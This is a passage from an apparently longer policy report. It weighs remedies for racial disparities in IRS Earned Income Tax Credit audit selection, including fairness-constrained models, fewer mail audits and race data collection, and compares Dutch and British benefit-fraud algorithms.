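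The researchers accept that, in the short run, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns and spend more on each. The IRS might cut the cost later by auditing more business returns by mail, which it said in 2023 it would study. Mail audits can check proof of business expenses, but they are less likely to uncover unreported income.

The IRS could also keep its current mix, in which about 4 percent of audited EITC returns have substantial business income, and select for total underreporting separately among returns with and without such income. Audit costs would change little, provided the simpler returns remained cheap to audit. In the simulations, this version selected more Black claimants than the unrestricted one, but still fewer than the IRS did. It is probably the most realistic version for an agency that is short of examiners.

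Low cost can also be a poor reason to choose an audit. Some of the cheapest audits are those in which the taxpayer never replies and the IRS disallows the credit. Black taxpayers reply less often, so a rule that favored cheap audits could lead the IRS to audit more of them, whether or not their claims were correct.

The best objection to changing the objective is that the IRS has to reduce losses from overclaimed credits. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper share of refundable credit payments rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. The simulated total-underreporting rule would recover less than half as much in credits per audit as the credit rule. But audits can't solve most of this problem under either rule, since about 400,000 audits under the credit rule found only $2.3 billion.

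### Choosing inputs and models with a smaller gap

If the IRS keeps looking for overclaimed credits, it can search for a model that does so with a smaller gap. Elzayn and colleagues dropped six inputs from their own model and lost little accuracy, which suggests this may be possible. An agency could train many versions with different inputs and settings, and calculate the tax found and the racial gap for each. It could then discard any version that another one beat on both measures and choose among the rest.

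The main risk in such a search is mistaking luck for improvement. The simulated rules selected at most about a thousand research-audited returns, so the model that scores best out of a hundred will do so partly by chance. The IRS would need a second set of research audits, kept out of the search, to check that model.

Dropping an input also discards any useful information it carries, so it may be better to change how the model uses it. For instance, if a father's number is missing from a birth record, the model could treat that as no information instead of as a warning sign. How the current software treats missing numbers is confidential.

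The IRS has made one change of this kind. In a September 2023 letter to Congress, Commissioner Werfel (2023) reported that the agency had adjusted how its risk scores use information about where children live. Testing suggested that the change would raise the return on audits and reduce disparities, but the letter included no figures.

A better model can't remove the whole gap while the objective stays the same, because even the oracle that ranked claimants by their true credit overclaims selected Black claimants more often than others.

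### Training a model with race probabilities

Instead of comparing finished models, an agency could train a model with a limit on the gap. The usual methods for doing this require a record of everyone's race. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that requires race probabilities for everyone but recorded race for only a small group.

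The method uses the same bounds as the audit study. Suppose the agency wants a gap of no more than α, which might be one percentage point. Training then works as follows:

1. The model learns to predict the outcome from all the data.
2. The software calculates the linear estimate of the model's racial gap and adds a penalty if it exceeds α.
3. Using the people whose race is known, it calculates the two average covariances and adds a penalty if either is negative.
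4. It raises the penalty for any limit the model still breaks, adjusts the model, and repeats.

If neither covariance is negative, the true gap is at least the weighted estimate and at most the linear one, so it can't exceed α. It can't be negative either, because the weighted estimate is never further from zero than the linear one and so can be the lower limit only if both are zero or higher. The researchers also repeat the training with the signs reversed, to allow for a gap in the other direction, and keep whichever model predicts better.

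The mathematical guarantee covers only the average result of picking a model at random from the many rounds of training. That average will approximately meet the limits, and the approximation improves with more data and more rounds. A particular model could still break a limit. In practice the researchers chose the model from the best single round, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The researchers tested the method by predicting who voted in Florida in 2016. They used 150,000 voters, treated race as known for only 1,500 of them, and tried four limits on each of three measures of the gap. On voters the model had not seen, the average gap stayed within the limit in all 12 cases. Three other approaches, including training only on the 1,500 voters of known race, met the limit in only one case in total. The new method was often about as accurate as the others while reducing the gap further,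 but it was less accurate when the researchers limited the gap in false positives.

Limiting the gap in audit rates would require only race and the model's scores for the same people. The North Carolina match provides both for about 277,000 EITC claimants, of whom the model would select about 4,000. Limiting the gap among people with the same errors would be much harder, because few people have both a research audit and a recorded race.

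The limit could also be challenged in court. The finished model would not need anyone's race or name to score a return, and it would give identical returns the same score. But the IRS would have chosen the model partly for its effect on racial groups. A taxpayer audited because of the limit could argue that this is intentional discrimination, which the Constitution restricts even when the government means well. Comparing finished models is less risky legally because race plays no part in training them, though the agency still considers race when it chooses one.

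The IRS has kept race probabilities out of audit selection. In a May 2023 letter to the Senate Finance Committee, Werfel wrote that researchers had used them only to study past audits and that the agency would not use them to pick individual taxpayers. He did not discuss using them to train the selection algorithm, and the agency is unlikely to try that under the federal policy in force since 2025.

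### Fewer mail audits

Auditing fewer EITC claimants by mail requires no new model and gives examiners time for other work. The table uses the weighted estimates to show how different cuts would have changed the 2014 audit rates, assuming each cut reduced both groups' rates by the same proportion.

| Change | Black taxpayers | Others | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
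| Halve audits of EITC claimants | 0.76% | 0.34% | 0.42 | 2.2 |
| Cut all audits by 30% | 0.87% | 0.30% | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| Halve audits of everyone else | 1.10% | 0.30% | 0.80 | 3.6 |

Halving audits of EITC claimants would cut the gap between Black and non-Black audit rates almost in half and also lower the ratio between them. Cutting all audits by the same proportion would shrink the gap in percentage points but leave Black taxpayers 2.9 times as likely to be audited as non-Black taxpayers. Halving only the audits of people who do not claim the credit would barely change the gap and would raise the ratio to 3.6.

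Auditing less would leave some overclaims unchecked, and people might claim more if they expected fewer audits. But Werfel wrote in his September letter that relying too heavily on audits to fix basic errors can leave fewer eligible people with their credits.

### Help before an audit

The IRS can also send a "soft notice," a letter that points out a possible error and asks the taxpayer to fix it without a formal audit. Werfel's letter described plans for early alerts about refundable credits. If the IRS used the same scores to choose recipients, Black taxpayers would probably receive more of these notices too, but a notice that didn't freeze the refund would do much less harm than an audit. However, people who claim a credit dishonestly can ignore it.

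Clearer audit letters might get more people to reply, so fewer eligible families would lose the credit by default. More replies would also improve the records that future models learn from. The letters would not change whom the IRS selects.

Congress could prevent some errors by simplifying the rules on claiming children, which the IRS can't do itself. For example, if a man could claim his girlfriend's son for the EITC without marrying her, his claim would no longer be an error, and the IRS would not need a birth record to check how they are related. Werfel suggested in May 2023 that simpler rules could reduce honest mistakes. But wider eligibility would cost the government more, and a rule about where a child lives would still be hard to check.

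Dishonest tax preparers are another target. Werfel reported early evidence that these preparers disproportionately serve minority communities, as do "ghost preparers", who take payment but don't identify themselves to the IRS. Pursuing both groups could reduce errors without burdening their clients, but how much this would narrow the gap is unknown.

### Should the IRS know taxpayers' race?

All of these remedies need repeated measurement, which would be easier if race were recorded. The tax scholar Jeremy Bearer-Friend raised this issue in a 2019 article, "Should the IRS Know Your Race?" Elzayn and colleagues cite it among works on how missing data limits research on taxes and race.

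Recording race would allow a single estimate of the gap instead of bounds. It would also allow reliable comparisons for Hispanic, Asian and Native American taxpayers, for whom names and addresses often predict race less accurately. Not knowing race makes it harder for IRS staff to discriminate deliberately, but it did not prevent the gap and made the gap harder to find.

The case against asking for race on tax forms is that the records could be misused, since an examiner who can see a taxpayer's race can act on it. Some people might also be less willing to file. This case has become stronger recently. Williamson and Chen (2026) conclude in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* that protections for taxpayers' privacy have eroded and that tax administration is becoming more political.

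An optional question on the tax return would be the simplest source of race data, but it fails if too few people answer, as the British benefits department found. A voluntary survey could be much smaller. If 100,000 randomly chosen taxpayers answered, about 12,000 would be Black. At the 2014 audit rates, an estimated gap of 0.81 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. People who distrust the IRS might be less likely to reply, and a larger sample would not fix that.

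The Census Bureau has race data for most Americans. Researchers have linked its records to tax data, mainly to study subjects other than taxes, such as economic opportunity. Elzayn and colleagues write that legal and institutional constraints currently limit their ability to link the records to study audits.

The IRS could use linkage without holding data on anyone's race. It could send its audit list to the statistics office, which would match the records and return only totals, as Statistics Netherlands did for student grants. This would keep most of the benefits of recording race and avoid much of the danger. But it would protect taxpayers only as long as the two agencies stayed separate in practice, and it would work only if both wanted to know the result.

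### What the IRS did after the study

In his May 2023 letter, Werfel acknowledged that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. He promised changes before the next filing season and wrote that the IRS was considering a broader audit objective than finding EITC overclaims.

By September the agency's own research had confirmed the study's general findings. Werfel announced that in fiscal year 2024 the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and three other refundable credits and move the resources to other work, with an emphasis on wealthy individuals, large partnerships and corporations. The agency was also testing two other ways to select EITC cases, and he promised to publish the results.

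The IRS cut Earned Income Tax Credit audits in fiscal year 2024, but it was less clear about how it would judge the effect on racial disparities. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), pointed out this problem. When the report came out that May, the IRS had no results from its efforts and no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. It planned to compare future results with the disparities found in earlier studies. TIGTA recommended a process for monitoring the work.

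### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The plan depended on having examiners who could move to more complex cases. In 2025 the IRS lost about a third of its revenue agents and tax examiners, according to Williamson and Chen. The extra enforcement money Congress provided in 2022 also ran out, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

The IRS started about 30 percent fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). Audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion. The division that handles small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March until the fiscal year ended in September.

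These cuts probably reduced the number of Black taxpayers facing audits, but they may not have made audits more equal. If the IRS had cut every kind of audit by 30 percent, the gap in percentage points would have shrunk, but the ratio of Black to non-Black audit rates would have stayed the same. If audits of business owners fell more than mail audits of EITC claimants, the ratio would have risen. Losing experienced examiners also makes it harder to look for hidden business income, the remedy with the strongest evidence.

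Audit rates by income give some indication of who is audited now. The IRS's *Compliance presence*, part of its annual data book, reports that the rate for tax year 2021 was 6.6 percent for people with incomes of $10 million or more, 3.9 percent for those between $5 million and $10 million, and 0.9 percent for those between $1 million and $5 million. Hood's *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (2026) reports that people with middle incomes are the least likely to be audited. Sam Brotman's *IRS Audit Statistics 2026*, a law firm's summary of the IRS figures, gives a rate of about 0.4 percent for people with incomes up to $25,000 and attributes it to enforcement of refundable credits.

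Audit rates by income can't show the racial gap, since much of it arose among people with similar incomes who claimed the same credit. The published estimates stop at tax year 2018, before the cuts to EITC audits and the new scoring model. The IRS does not appear to have published the results of its two pilots. Williamson and Chen report that the agency indefinitely paused or canceled many of its modernization efforts in 2025, but it is unclear whether the pilots were among them.

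### The Dutch and British remedies

The Dutch government reversed the decisions against students that relied on DUO's risk profile. This undid the penalties, but the students had already been through the home visits. DUO's move to random visits removes any gap in selection, but if the results of its 2014 checks were reliable, DUO would need about 11 times as many random visits as targeted ones to find the same number of cases.

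Britain chose to keep its model and retrain it. In July 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) promised to reduce the age and nationality differences and then repeat its fairness analysis. According to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), the department had not published the outcome by April 2026 but was expected to describe the retraining in an assessment later that year.

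Referrals of UK and non-UK nationals proved correct about equally often, so if DWP retrains the model simply to bring their referral rates closer together, the model may pass over some requests that are as suspicious as the ones it refers. Retraining makes more sense for older claimants, whose referrals were correct less often.

Trendall reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a referral. DWP credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud. The model's small savings weaken the argument that its benefits justify its uneven burden. The retraining can't correct an ethnic gap that DWP has no way to measure.
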